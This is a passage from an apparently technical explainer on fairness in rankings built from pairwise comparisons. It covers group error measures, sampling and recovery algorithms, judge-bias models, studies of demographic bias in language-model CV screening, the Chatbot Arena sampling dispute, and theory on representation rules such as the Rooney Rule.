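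Resampling also adds noise to an already noisy ranking, so the resampled group errors tend to be higher than the original ones. This increase cancels out of the error difference only if both groups have similar precision. If the Bs have far fewer comparisons, the interval will tend to be too high, so the auditor should check whether the original difference is near the middle of the interval.

### Controlling group errors while collecting comparisons

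So far, the comparisons were already complete when the auditor measured the errors. Gorantla and Ahmadian (2024), in *Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, instead consider an algorithm that chooses each pair in light of earlier results and continues until the errors are fairly distributed. They define a person's error *d* as the largest gap between that person's true score and that of any worse person ranked above them. It is zero if nobody worse ranks higher. For a group *G*, the error is

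$$\text{err}_G = \Big(\sum_{i \in G} d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is the sum of the members' errors. As *p* grows, larger errors count for more, until only the worst-treated member matters. On the true scores in our example, the group errors are:

| | Ranking 1, A and B | Ranking 2, A and B | Ranking 3, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0 and 4 | 6 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| *p* = 2 | 0 and 2 | 3.7 and 5.5 | 0 and 0 |
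| *p* very large | 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

Unlike Ahnert and colleagues' group error, this measure detects the judges' bias in Ranking 1. Each mistake counts only against the person ranked too low, so ranking A4 above B5 adds to the Bs' error but not the As'.

A second formula combines the groups:

$$\text{err} = \Big(\sum_{G} w_G\,\text{err}_G^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

The exponent *q* determines how much the measure penalizes an unequal split of error between groups. Suppose both groups have a weight of 1, and one ranking has group errors of 0 and 4 while another has 2 and 2. With *q* = 1, both rankings score 4. With *q* = 2, they score 4 and about 2.8. When *q* is very large, only the worse-off group counts, and they score 4 and 2. The weights *w* determine whether group size matters. When *p* and *q* are both 1, a weight of 1 compares the groups' total errors, and a weight of 1 divided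 by the group's size compares their average errors. When *p* and *q* are both very large, the measure becomes the largest error of any individual, regardless of group.

Gorantla and Ahmadian illustrate the need for this with nine items, six from a majority group and three from a minority. Neighbouring scores are 0.09 apart, and no item in any of three example rankings has an error of more than 0.09, so an older standard that looks only at the worst error treats all three as equally good. In the first, however, each minority item has an error of 0.09 and no majority item has any. That ranking also has two majority items and one minority item in every three consecutive places, so proportional representation did not protect the minority from bearing all of the error. The paper prefers the third ranking, where it says each group has an error of 0.09. (It gives 0.09 as the combined error too,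 although with *p* = *q* = 1 and equal weights the two should add up to 0.18.)

How many comparisons are necessary depends on *p* and *q*. The algorithm must produce a ranking whose combined error is below a tolerance ε with high probability. For algorithms that don't know the group labels, and apart from a logarithmic factor, the number grows like this:

| *p* and *q* | Comparisons grow in proportion to | Effect of doubling the number of people |
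|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | *n*³/ε² | 8 times as many |
| Both 2 | *n*²/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Both very large | *n*/ε² | twice as many |

When the errors of *n* people add up, each error has to stay below about ε/*n* to keep the total below ε. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, each person needs about (*n*/ε)² comparisons, or *n*³/ε² in total. The paper achieves this number by running an existing algorithm with a stricter tolerance, and proves that no algorithm of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

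A second algorithm uses the group labels to rank each group separately, then merges the lists by comparing the best remaining member of each. For two groups of equal size, with total errors and *p* = *q* = 1, its upper bound also grows as *n*³/ε², so the bounds don't show accuracy improving any faster in this case. The paper's lower bound for algorithms that know the labels applies only to algorithms that compare people within the same group, so it remains unclear how much the labels can help in theory.

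Group labels did help in simulations. The researchers took data on criminal defendants and German borrowers, treated the scores as true, and used them to generate noisy comparisons. Over 20 runs of each algorithm, the one that used the labels almost always reached a given error with fewer comparisons. Its advantage was large when *p* and *q* were small and nearly vanished when they were large. Minorities gained the most, because an algorithm without labels may rarely compare members of a small group, whereas ranking each group separately guarantees them some comparisons.

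Both algorithms assume that the comparisons follow the true scores, apart from chance, so they protect groups from noise and from a lack of comparisons but not from biased judges. Gorantla and Ahmadian describe the scores in these data sets as biased by race, gender or age. If our judges supplied the comparisons, either algorithm could return Ranking 1 and meet its tolerance on the perceived scores, even though the error on the true scores would be 4 for the Bs and 0 for the As.

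## How sampling and recovery methods change the results

Gorantla and Ahmadian's algorithms choose each pair based on earlier results. Most organisers instead pick people by a fixed scheme and pass the judges' choices to a standard recovery algorithm. The scheme and the algorithm both affect how a group fares, even if the judges stay the same. Ahnert and colleagues tested three sampling schemes with four recovery algorithms, with and without a final reordering of the list, and measured exposure difference, error difference and overall error each time.

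### The simulation

They simulated 400 people in two groups of 200, with a bias against one group, called B as in our example. Everyone's true score came from the same normal distribution. Each B also received a bias drawn from a second normal distribution, half as wide as the first, so the judges marked some Bs down more than others. The researchers set the parameters so that the stronger person would win 75% of comparisons on average, and As would win 75% of their comparisons with Bs. In our ten-person example, As win 71% of these mixed comparisons, so the bias is about as strong as in the simulation.

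In each of 500 rounds, the program picked 80 people (20% of the total), paired them at random and drew a winner for each pair from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. This produced 20,000 comparisons, an average of 100 per person. The researchers ran each combination ten times and took the median.

Random sampling, the simplest scheme, ignores group membership. Oversampling takes three-quarters of the 80 people from group B, so each B ends up with about 150 comparisons and each A with about 50. Organisers might do this if a group rarely gets compared, or as a form of affirmative action. Rank-based sampling favours past winners by recovering interim rankings and giving people near the top a much higher chance of being in the next round, while those at the bottom keep a small chance. This imitates how items already near the top get a head start and how successful people are keener to compete again.

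### Four recovery algorithms

David's Score, which the statistician Herbert David proposed in 1987, adds up wins and subtracts losses:

$$DS_i = w_i + \bar{w}_i - l_i - \bar{l}_i$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of person *i*'s shares of wins against each opponent, and *l<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of the shares of losses. The terms with bars weight each share by the opponent's total, so a win against a frequent winner counts for more. The score is quick to compute, but it uses only a person's opponents and their results, so someone who beats everyone in a circle of weak opponents and rarely meets anyone outside it can rank too high.

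RankCentrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, ranks people by how much time a random walk on the comparison graph spends at each of them. The walk tends to move from each person to people who beat them. If one person wins 73 of 100 comparisons against another, the walk between them spends 73% of its time at the first and 27% at the second, which is also the ratio of their strengths in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

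GNNRank trains a neural network on the comparison graph. It assumes that people who do about equally well against the same opponents should rank close together. It needs far more computing power than the other methods.

Fairness-Aware PageRank adapts Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. It also uses a random walk, but it divides the total score equally between the groups. In our example, the As hold 82% of the total recovered strength and the Bs 18%. Equalising the totals means multiplying every B's strength by 4.5 relative to the As', which exactly undoes the 1.5-point bias. This works because the groups really are equally good. The other three algorithms don't use group labels.

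### Two ways to reorder the result

The researchers then applied two methods that change a finished ranking. FA\*IR moves members of group B up until the list meets its table of minimum counts. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports a target of 60%, although group B was half of the population. The higher target makes sense because FA\*IR's minimum counts are lower than the target share. At the corrected significance level for a list of 100, raising the target from 50% to 60% raises the guaranteed number of group B members from 40 to 50.

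EPIRA, published by Kathleen Cachel and Elke Rundensteiner in 2023, makes as few swaps as possible to bring the exposure ratio to a chosen bound. Cachel and Rundensteiner tried bounds of 0.9 and 0.99.

### What the simulation found

| Method | Exposure difference | Error difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's Score, RankCentrality | Bs under-represented; oversampling hides this for a while | near zero, but Bs ranked less accurately under rank-based sampling | higher than Fairness-Aware PageRank |
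| GNNRank | Bs under-represented | as above, but the smallest gap of the three group-blind methods under rank-based sampling | lowest of the three under rank-based sampling |
| Fairness-Aware PageRank | Bs slightly over-represented | small under every scheme | lowest without reordering |
| Any of the first three, then FA\*IR | small | often larger than before | much lower; GNNRank with FA\*IR is best of all |
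| Any of the first three, then EPIRA | small | no improvement | no improvement |

Under random sampling, the group-blind algorithms gave similar results, so the researchers see little reason to use GNNRank there, since it needs more computation. In simulations without bias, GNNRank was at least as accurate as David's Score and RankCentrality.

Rank-based sampling was the only scheme that clearly increased the difference in error between the groups. The judges' bias puts more members of group A near the top, so group A gets more comparisons and more accurate ranks, while mistakes among the rarely compared members of group B go uncorrected.

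Fairness-Aware PageRank did well partly because the simulation fits its assumption that the groups deserve equal totals. The researchers gave both groups the same distribution of true scores. If the Bs' true scores had been lower, the same correction would have added errors. When the researchers plotted true scores against ranks, the two groups overlapped as they should, but even in this simulation the order within each group was less accurate than RankCentrality's.

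EPIRA fixed exposure but left the errors because a few moves near the top are enough to change exposure. In Ranking 1, moving B5 from third place to first raises the exposure ratio from 0.66 to 1.03, above either bound, but corrects only one of the four discordant pairs. FA\*IR moves many more people because its minimum counts apply all the way down the list. Its good results depend on a target that the researchers found to work best by checking the true scores. An organiser without those scores would have to guess the target.

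GNNRank with FA\*IR had the lowest overall error, but a difference in error between groups remained under rank-based sampling. Ahnert and colleagues therefore think Fairness-Aware PageRank may still be the better choice when past winners get more comparisons.

### Why oversampling only seemed to help

With David's Score and RankCentrality, oversampling group B brought the exposure difference close to zero, but giving a disadvantaged group more chances to compete does not offset the bias. The program pairs people at random, so As and Bs face the same mix of opponents. If As win 75% of their comparisons with Bs, and everyone wins half of the comparisons within their own group, the As' overall win rate is 25 percentage points higher than the Bs' under both random sampling (62.5% against 37.5%) and oversampling (about 69% against 44%).

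Ahnert and colleagues found the real reason by looking at where RankCentrality had placed people. Members of group B still ranked lower on average than members of group A, but group B was at both ends of the list, with group A in between.

The effect of extra comparisons is easiest to see in David's Score, which adds up results instead of averaging them. Suppose two people each win 60% of their comparisons, one against 50 opponents and the other against 150. Leaving out the terms with bars, the first scores 30 − 20 = 10 and the second 90 − 60 = 30. If both win only 40%, they score −10 and −30. Extra comparisons therefore raise the scores of people who win more than half the time and lower the scores of those who win less.

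A group split between the top and bottom of a ranking gains exposure because first place gets much more attention than any other. Suppose the Bs in a list of ten hold places 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Their average place is 6, compared with 5 for the As, but their exposure is 0.507, compared with 0.401 for the As. The exposure difference of +0.106 suggests that the ranking favours the Bs, but the parity difference, which compares how often each group ranks higher in mixed pairs, is −0.20, which favours the As.

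The effect also fades as comparisons accumulate. With David's Score this is expected because everyone eventually meets everyone else, so the number of opponents no longer differs. The effect also depends on group sizes. With RankCentrality, if group B made up less than 45% or more than 55% of the population, only extreme sampling rates (over 80% or under 20% from group B) could offset the bias. Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on oversampling to correct bias. Oversampling is still legitimate when a group has too few comparisons for precise scores.

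### Faces and ages

To test these findings on human judgements, the researchers needed a dataset with comparisons, true scores and a bias. The only suitable one they found was IMDB-WIKI-SbS, which contains 250,249 judgements of which of two people is older, covering 9,150 photographs. Many of its age and gender labels were wrong, so they replaced them. They estimated each person's age and gender with face-recognition software, and looked up the gender and date of birth of the actors named in the captions. They dropped every photograph for which the two sources gave ages more than five years apart.

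This left 6,123 images. The men in them were older on average than the women, so the equal-merit assumption did not hold. Balancing the ages left 2,403 images of each gender, or 4,806 in total. They couldn't choose new pairs for this test, so they applied the sampling schemes to the existing comparisons.

As in the simulation, all three group-blind algorithms placed men too high, and their errors were larger for women. The differences look tiny, plotted in the paper on an axis from −0.01 to 0.01, partly because the list is long. With two equal groups, the worst possible exposure difference is −0.052 for 400 people and −0.021 for 4,806, so a difference of −0.01 in the longer list would be about half the worst case.

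Several other results did not carry over:

- Oversampling women did not reduce their under-representation under David's Score or RankCentrality. The caption of the figure that shows these results says that it did, but the same wording appears in Ahnert and colleagues' 2024 version, which used the unbalanced images and found a partial improvement. The caption is probably a leftover.
- GNNRank was no more accurate than the simpler methods, even under rank-based sampling. The judges had compared each pair only once, so the graph showed who won but not how often. The researchers think this gave the network too little to learn from.
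- Fairness-Aware PageRank over-represented women and was less accurate than the other algorithms, both overall and for women. Men won 62.7% of mixed comparisons, compared with the As' 75% in the simulation, so the method was correcting for a larger bias than the data contained.
- FA\*IR could not be tested at all, because the available software handles at most 400 people and crashed on the longer list. EPIRA made little difference.

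Fairness-Aware PageRank also did worse on the balanced images, so the small bias explains its poor result better than the age difference between the men and women in the photographs, which the 2024 version offered as a second explanation. The bias may be even smaller than 62.7% suggests. The 2024 version gives the same figure, so that figure may partly reflect the men's greater age in the unbalanced set.

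The best method in the simulation has not been tested on human judgements, and the second best made the one real ranking worse. An organiser would need to know roughly how strong the bias is before choosing a group-aware algorithm, but can't learn this from the comparisons alone.

### Estimating each judge's bias

A different approach models the judges. BARP, short for Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons, is a method that Ferrara developed with four co-authors and presents in chapter 6.1 of the thesis. It gives each judge *k* a bias term *θ<sub>k</sub>*, which the judge adds to the score of everyone in one of the groups:

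$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ for judge } k) = \frac{e^{s_i+\theta_k g_i}}{e^{s_i+\theta_k g_i}+e^{s_j+\theta_k g_j}}$$

Here *g* is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. It doesn't matter which group the analyst chooses, because *θ* can be positive or negative. A judge with a *θ* of −1.5 for group B sees B5 as 3.5, as in our example, while a judge with a *θ* of 0 sees the true 5. When a judge compares two members of group B, the bias terms cancel. The model can also include terms for other attributes, or for intersections such as Black women.

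The analyst looks for the scores and bias terms that make the observed choices most probable. The program starts with every value at zero, then alternates between improving the scores with the bias terms fixed and improving the bias terms with the scores fixed. It stops when further changes hardly raise the likelihood. In Ferrara's tests, the ranking was almost stable after about 100 repetitions.

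BARP requires a record of which judge made each comparison, which often doesn't exist. Ahnert and colleagues left such methods out of their study for this reason. BARP also needs enough comparisons. The number required grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, so ranking twice as many people takes slightly more than twice as many comparisons. The total matters most, but for a given total, it is slightly better to have a few judges make many comparisons each than many judges make a few each. It hardly matters whether the judges share the work equally.

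Ferrara simulated 100 items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 50 judges who made 100 comparisons each. As the judges' average bias grew, the rankings from the plain Bradley–Terry model and RankCentrality moved further from the true ranking, while BARP's hardly changed. Two older models that allow for unreliable judges did no better than the plain one. When some judges strongly favoured one group and others strongly favoured the other, these models misclassified them as deliberately giving wrong answers. FA\*IR corrected part of the error when judges shared a bias, but didn't help when their biases cancelled out on average. BARP also estimated each judge's bias well, with a mean squared error below 0.3 for biases spread evenly between −5 and 5, which have a variance of 8.3.

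The model has a weakness that these results don't show. Like the plain Bradley–Terry model, it can't distinguish a bias that all judges share from a real difference in merit. The comparisons determine how the judges' biases differ, but not their average bias. Ferrara assumes that the groups have no systematic difference in true scores, but the formula that the program maximises doesn't include this assumption, so the split between bias and merit depends on where the program starts and how it searches from there. A safer version would require both groups to have the same average score.

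Ferrara applied BARP to the original IMDB-WIKI-SbS labels from 4,091 crowdworkers, who had each made about 60 comparisons. The estimated biases formed a bell curve centred near zero, so the average judge seemed to favour neither men nor women. Using corrected labels and real ages, Ahnert and colleagues found an average bias. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because BARP cannot measure a bias that all judges share.

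Ferrara also checked BARP's estimates of each worker's bias against the worker's mistakes. Workers with an estimated bias toward seeing men as older were more likely to pick the man when the woman was older, and the estimated bias had no relation to mistakes about two people of the same gender. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the estimates and the mistakes come from the same comparisons. A worker who misjudges several older women by chance gets both a higher estimated bias and a higher error rate. Ferrara reads the bias as a number of years, but BARP was not given the ages, so its estimates are in the units of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

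In a second test, the "judges" were three measures of 1,000 US law students: admissions test scores, undergraduate grades and first-year law school grades. For each measure, Ferrara drew 10,000 pairs of students and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner.

| Estimated bias | Admissions test | Undergraduate grades | First-year law grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.33 | −0.36 | +0.07 |
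| Race (white or non-white) | −1.53 | −0.73 | −1.79 |

BARP ranked white and non-white students much more similarly than the plain model did. In the comparisons, the racial gap is about one point smaller in undergraduate grades than in law school grades. The remaining gap could be bias in the measures or a difference in preparation, depending on whether the equal-merit assumption holds. Ferrara cites unequal access to education as the reason for correcting the gap.

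### Language models as judges

Language models make comparisons cheaper, so organisers can run far more of them, but the models have their own biases. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on CVs without names. For each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, the team wrote one neutral CV and 40 versions that added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and gender. Each model compared every version with the neutral CV in both orders, since models may favour the candidate they see first.

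A fair model would give all eight groups the same win rate. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the scale of our example. Chance alone would produce some gap even if a model were fair, so the stronger evidence is that the models largely agreed on the order of the groups. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of 8, and Indian candidates did worst, with an average rank of about 6.6. Men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Indian and Malay candidates, so an audit of gender alone could have missed both differences.

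Removing names did not hide ethnicity, because one model could identify it almost perfectly from the languages on a CV. In a separate test, where the CVs differed only in the stated language, all four models tested chose the Chinese-associated version most often. None of the advertisements required a particular language, although an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, might still value Mandarin. When Tan and colleagues asked the models to give reasons before deciding, the average gap widened slightly, to 7.2 points, but the effect varied between models and was not statistically significant.

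The direction of gender bias depends on the model. In *FAIRE* (2025), models ranked male and female versions of CVs:

| Model | Average rank, men | Average rank, women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.11 | 1.89 |

If each ranking contained one man and one woman, as the sums of 3 suggest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first 89% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 2.1 points. But when two CVs are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference can decide every comparison, so these tests show the direction of a bias better than its size. Companies have since replaced all three models.

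*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which found that models prefer women. In one of them, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The review suggests that whether models favor women or men may depend on how the task is worded and on gendered language in the job description. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The gender gap was more consistent across models than the differences by race.

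An organiser could treat several language models as separate judges and use BARP to correct for their biases. This would help where models disagree, as they do about gender in *FAIRE*. It would not reliably help with the ethnic order that Tan and colleagues found, because most models shared it and BARP could count a shared bias as merit.

The way organisers pair candidates also affects how accurate the ranking is. Ahnert and colleagues always paired the sampled people at random. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated several ways of ranking 1,000 texts by how biased their language is. In every set-up, pairing texts with similar current scores gave a more accurate ranking than random pairing, which fits the fact that even matches are the most informative. The Bradley–Terry model also did better than Elo, the chess system that updates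 scores after every game. With 12,000 pairwise comparisons, the ranking reached a correlation of 0.92 with the true order. Asking the judge to rank ten texts at a time reached 0.93 at an eighth of the cost.

To simulate a biased judge, Haak and Schaer shifted the perceived scores of up to 200 randomly chosen texts by 200 points on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The shifts did the most damage when the true scores followed a bell curve, probably because many texts then have similar scores, so a shift moves a text past more of its neighbours. The simulation had no groups, so it doesn't show whether pairing by score treats groups equally.

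### Unequal sampling on a public leaderboard

On leaderboards of language models, the models are the candidates and members of the public are the judges. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. Single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while the 83 models with openly available weights received 30% between them.

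Collecting ten times as many comparisons reduces the standard error of a score to about a third, but under the Bradley–Terry model it doesn't by itself raise the score.

Removing models is the first of two other effects that can change the order. The site had officially retired 47 models, but it had cut the sampling rate of 205 almost to zero without notice. The 205 included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Removal matters mainly because voters' questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a model removed early keeps a score based on the old questions.

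In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the early comparisons used the first task and most of the later ones used the second. When D left halfway through, its early losses still counted, but it had no chance to win later comparisons. Its final rank was too low, and the ranks of the other three models changed too.

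The second effect is that comparisons provide training data. Companies that run their own models for the site can see users' prompts, so they collect more prompts when their models appear more often. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from the site. On a test made of similar prompts, these versions beat a standard competitor 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. More sampling can thus raise a model's later scores by making it better at the leaderboard's questions, which does not happen when photographs are ranked.

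The site's operator disputes parts of this account. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and announced improvements. The site, now called Arena, says that any company can submit as many models as there is capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

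The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is only noise. That is true, but a company that is allowed to publish the better of the two scores still benefits from the gap.

The paper recommends that Arena return to a sampling method its organisers once proposed, which gives the most comparisons to the models whose scores are least certain.

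## Where the measures conflict with each other and with accuracy

A repair can improve a ranking by one measure and make it worse by another. In the simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, FA\*IR gave group B a fair share of the top places and made the whole ranking more accurate, but it often increased the difference in error between the groups. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no algorithm can avoid them, while others depend on whether the groups really differ in merit.

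### Equal attention or attention in proportion to merit

Let *E* be a group's average exposure and *Y* its average merit. Equal exposure requires *E<sub>B</sub>*/*E<sub>A</sub>* to be 1. Exposure in proportion to merit requires the disparate treatment ratio to be 1, and we can write that ratio as

$$\frac{E_B/Y_B}{E_A/Y_A} = \frac{E_B}{E_A}\cdot\frac{Y_A}{Y_B}$$

If both ratios are 1, then *Y<sub>A</sub>*/*Y<sub>B</sub>* must also be 1, so a ranking can meet both standards only if the groups have the same average merit. The conflict is small when average merit is nearly equal. In the job example from Singh and Joachims, the women are on average 0.03 less relevant than the men, so equal exposure gives them 4% more attention than their relevance would justify.

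According to *Fairness in Ranking*, equal exposure addresses bias already in the scores, while proportional exposure addresses the steep drop in attention from one position to the next. An auditor who trusts the scores therefore has no reason to insist on equal exposure. If the auditor assumes that the groups have equal merit, both standards require the same exposure.

Sometimes no ranking can give groups attention in proportion to merit. With five people in each of groups A and B and logarithmic position weights, group B gets 0.54 times as much attention as group A if every B comes last, and 1.85 times as much if every B comes first. If average merit is 3 for the As and 1.5 for the Bs, the Bs should get half as much attention as the As, but they get more than that even when they all come last. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates who belong to neither group, which widens the range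 of possible ratios.

Equal exposure is always possible if the system can randomise, but it can make the ranking much less useful. In the job example it reduced usefulness by only 0.4%, but the loss would be more than a fifth if the women's relevance were about 0.02. If all the relevant candidates are in one group and the other group keeps growing, the ranking's usefulness under equal exposure falls towards zero.

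### Accurate rankings that fail parity

If the judges were right and the Bs really are 1.5 points weaker, Ranking 1 has no discordant pairs. Group error is then zero for both groups, and every entry in the accuracy matrix is 1. But the parity difference is still −0.52, and the Bs have only one of the first four places.

A perfect ranking always satisfies measures of accuracy for each group because it contains no errors, but it can violate measures of representation because they don't depend on merit.

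The conflict disappears if the groups have the same distribution of true scores, apart from the effects of chance and ties. For pairwise parity alone, it is enough that a random B is as likely to outscore a random A as the reverse. Suppose the As are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the Bs 3.8, 3.6, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.6. The correct order is then A, A, B, B, B, A, B, B, A, A. The Bs win 13 of the 25 mixed pairs, so the parity difference is 0.04, as close to zero as it can be. But the As' scores are more spread out, so As take both ends of the list. There is no B in the first two places, and the exposure difference is −0.12. The measures of representation can therefore conflict with one another even when the ranking is perfect.

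### One repair, two worlds

LinkedIn's method turns Ranking 1 into Ranking 3. Whether this makes the ranking more accurate depends on why the Bs scored lower. We can measure overall error the same way as group error, but over all 45 pairs.

If the 1.5-point gap is bias, Ranking 1 has four discordant pairs with a gap of one point each, and the squared gaps of all pairs add up to 200. Its error is √(4/200), or 0.141, and the repair that produces Ranking 3 reduces this to zero. If the gap is real, Ranking 3 has four discordant pairs with a gap of half a point each. For example, it puts B5, worth 3.5, above A4, worth 4. The squared gaps of all pairs now add up to 256.25, so the repair raises the error from zero to √(1/256.25), or 0.0625.

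| True gap between the groups | Bias of the judges | Error of Ranking 1 | Error of Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Ranking 3 is correct if the Bs are truly less than one point weaker than the As, and Ranking 1 is correct if they are between one and two points weaker. So the organiser only needs to know whether bias accounts for more than half a point of the gap. All three rows of the table produce the same choices, so the organiser can't learn this from the comparisons and needs outside evidence, such as the real ages in the face data.

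### When a rule about representation raises quality

In 2002 the National Football League began requiring teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Many companies have since adopted versions of this requirement, known as the Rooney Rule. Critics say it makes committees pass over stronger candidates, while defenders say biased committees already do so without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when each side is right.

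In their model, a committee picks a few finalists from a large pool. Candidates' true potential follows the same power law in every group, and the chance of a potential above *t* is *t*<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>. When δ is 1, one person in 100 has a potential above 10. A small δ means that a few stars far outperform everyone else, as with citations or book sales. The committee judges majority candidates' potential correctly but divides each minority candidate's potential by a bias factor β. Our judges do the same to strengths in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, because taking 1.5 points off a score *s* divides the strength *e<sup>s</sup>* by about 4.5.

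If all the finalists are from the majority, the rule replaces the weakest of them with the best minority candidate. Suppose there are two finalists and the bias is so strong that the committee never picks a minority candidate by choice. On average, the second-best majority candidate has δ/(1+δ) times the potential of the best. If the minority is *r* times as large as the majority, its best member has *r*<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> times that potential. The rule therefore raises the average quality of the finalists if

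$$r > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}$$

When δ is 1, this means that the minority must be more than a quarter of the size of the majority. With milder bias, a minority candidate who misses the shortlist is more likely to have deserved it, so the condition is stricter. For two finalists, the rule helps if

$$\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\,r^{\frac{1}{1+\delta}}\,(1+c)^{\frac{1+2\delta}{1+\delta}}\left[1-\left(1+\frac{1}{c}\right)^{-\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}}\left(1+\frac{\delta}{(1+\delta)(1+c)}\right)\right] > 1$$

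where *c* = *r*β<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>. Solving this for δ = 1 gives the smallest bias at which the rule pays off:

| Size of the minority relative to the majority | The rule raises average quality if β is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 8.9 |
| 25% or less | no bias is large enough |

The formula is for large pools, but with 50 majority applicants it is already accurate to about 1%. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

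The rule can raise average quality even when it usually picks the weaker person. With a minority 30% as large as the majority and a bias factor of 10, the new finalist is better than the one displaced only 40% of the time. The average still rises slightly because the new finalist is occasionally much better. The case for the rule is stronger if potential has an upper limit, as a test score does. Then, with two finalists, groups of equal size and a large pool, the rule raises average quality under any bias that lowers the scores of even the best minority candidates.

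Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate the bias from past hires. If the groups are the same size, δ is 1 and two of ten hires came from the minority, the most likely bias factor is 2. The formula assumes that the groups have equal merit and counts any shortfall in minority hires as bias, so it can't show whether the shortfall comes from bias or from a difference in merit.

### Minimum counts for a whole ranking

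*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model from shortlists to rankings. The judges again undervalue everyone in a group by the same factor. The rule sets a minimum number of group members in the first *k* places, for every *k*. A ranking's quality is the sum of people's true values, each weighted by the attention that person's place gets.

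They first prove that the right minimums always recover the best possible ranking, however strong the bias. These minimums are the group's counts in the true ranking. In our example, they are one B in the first two places, two in the first four and so on, and the rule then turns Ranking 1 into Ranking 3. This works because a uniform bias never changes the order within a group, so the organiser only needs to know which group each place belongs to.

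Without the true ranking, the organiser has to make an assumption about the groups' true values. If both groups' values come from the same distribution, of any shape, the protected group's expected number in the first *k* places is its share of the pool times *k*. Large deviations from this number are rare. For example, in a pool of 500 As and 500 Bs, the chance that the true top 100 contains 35 or fewer Bs is at most 1.1%.

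Proportional minimums should therefore work well. Celis and colleagues prove that, if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quality of a ranking with these minimums approaches the best possible as the list gets longer, as long as attention doesn't fall too steeply and neither group is smaller than the list. Suppose the judges take a third off the value of every B in that pool of 1,000. No B then scores above 0.67, but about 167 As do, so As fill the whole top 100, with an average true value of about 0.90. A rule that half of the places must go to Bs raises the average to about 0.95. Unlike methods that rescale the scores, this rule doesn't require the organiser to know how strong the bias is.

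The team then used the scores of about 385,000 candidates, a quarter of them women, in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They treated the scores as the candidates' true quality and simulated an employer who undervalued women and ranked 100 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the pool, improved the ranking. When the employer was unbiased, the requirement hardly lowered the ranking's quality unless the minimum was very high.

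Another test assumed that the exam understated women's ability by enough to explain the whole difference in average scores. With 10,000 places to fill, women's quotas of 11% to 19.4% raised the average ability of those admitted. The best quota was 15%, well below women's 25% share of the candidates. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, so fewer women were at the very top even after the correction. When selection is this strict, equal average ability is not enough to justify a proportional quota.

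### Objections to the theory

Both models assume that the groups are equally good, which Kleinberg and Raghavan present as a simplification. If the assumption is false, a proportional rule can lower quality, as in the last row of the two-worlds table. Celis and colleagues add that a manager who doesn't want to hire anyone from a group can still reject all its members at the interview. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers repeated selections, in the hope that a panel's bias will shrink as it sees how good the candidates are. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the theory to people who belong to several undervalued groups at once. In the model by Celis and colleagues, such biases multiply, so factors of 0.8 and 0.7 reduce a person's perceived value to 56% of their true value.

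Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, model judges whose estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one of them. Someone with a noisy estimate is more likely to look outstanding by luck, so selecting the highest estimates gives the noisier group too many places whenever fewer than half of the candidates are selected. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates then always raise the average quality of those selected, even though the judges are unbiased.

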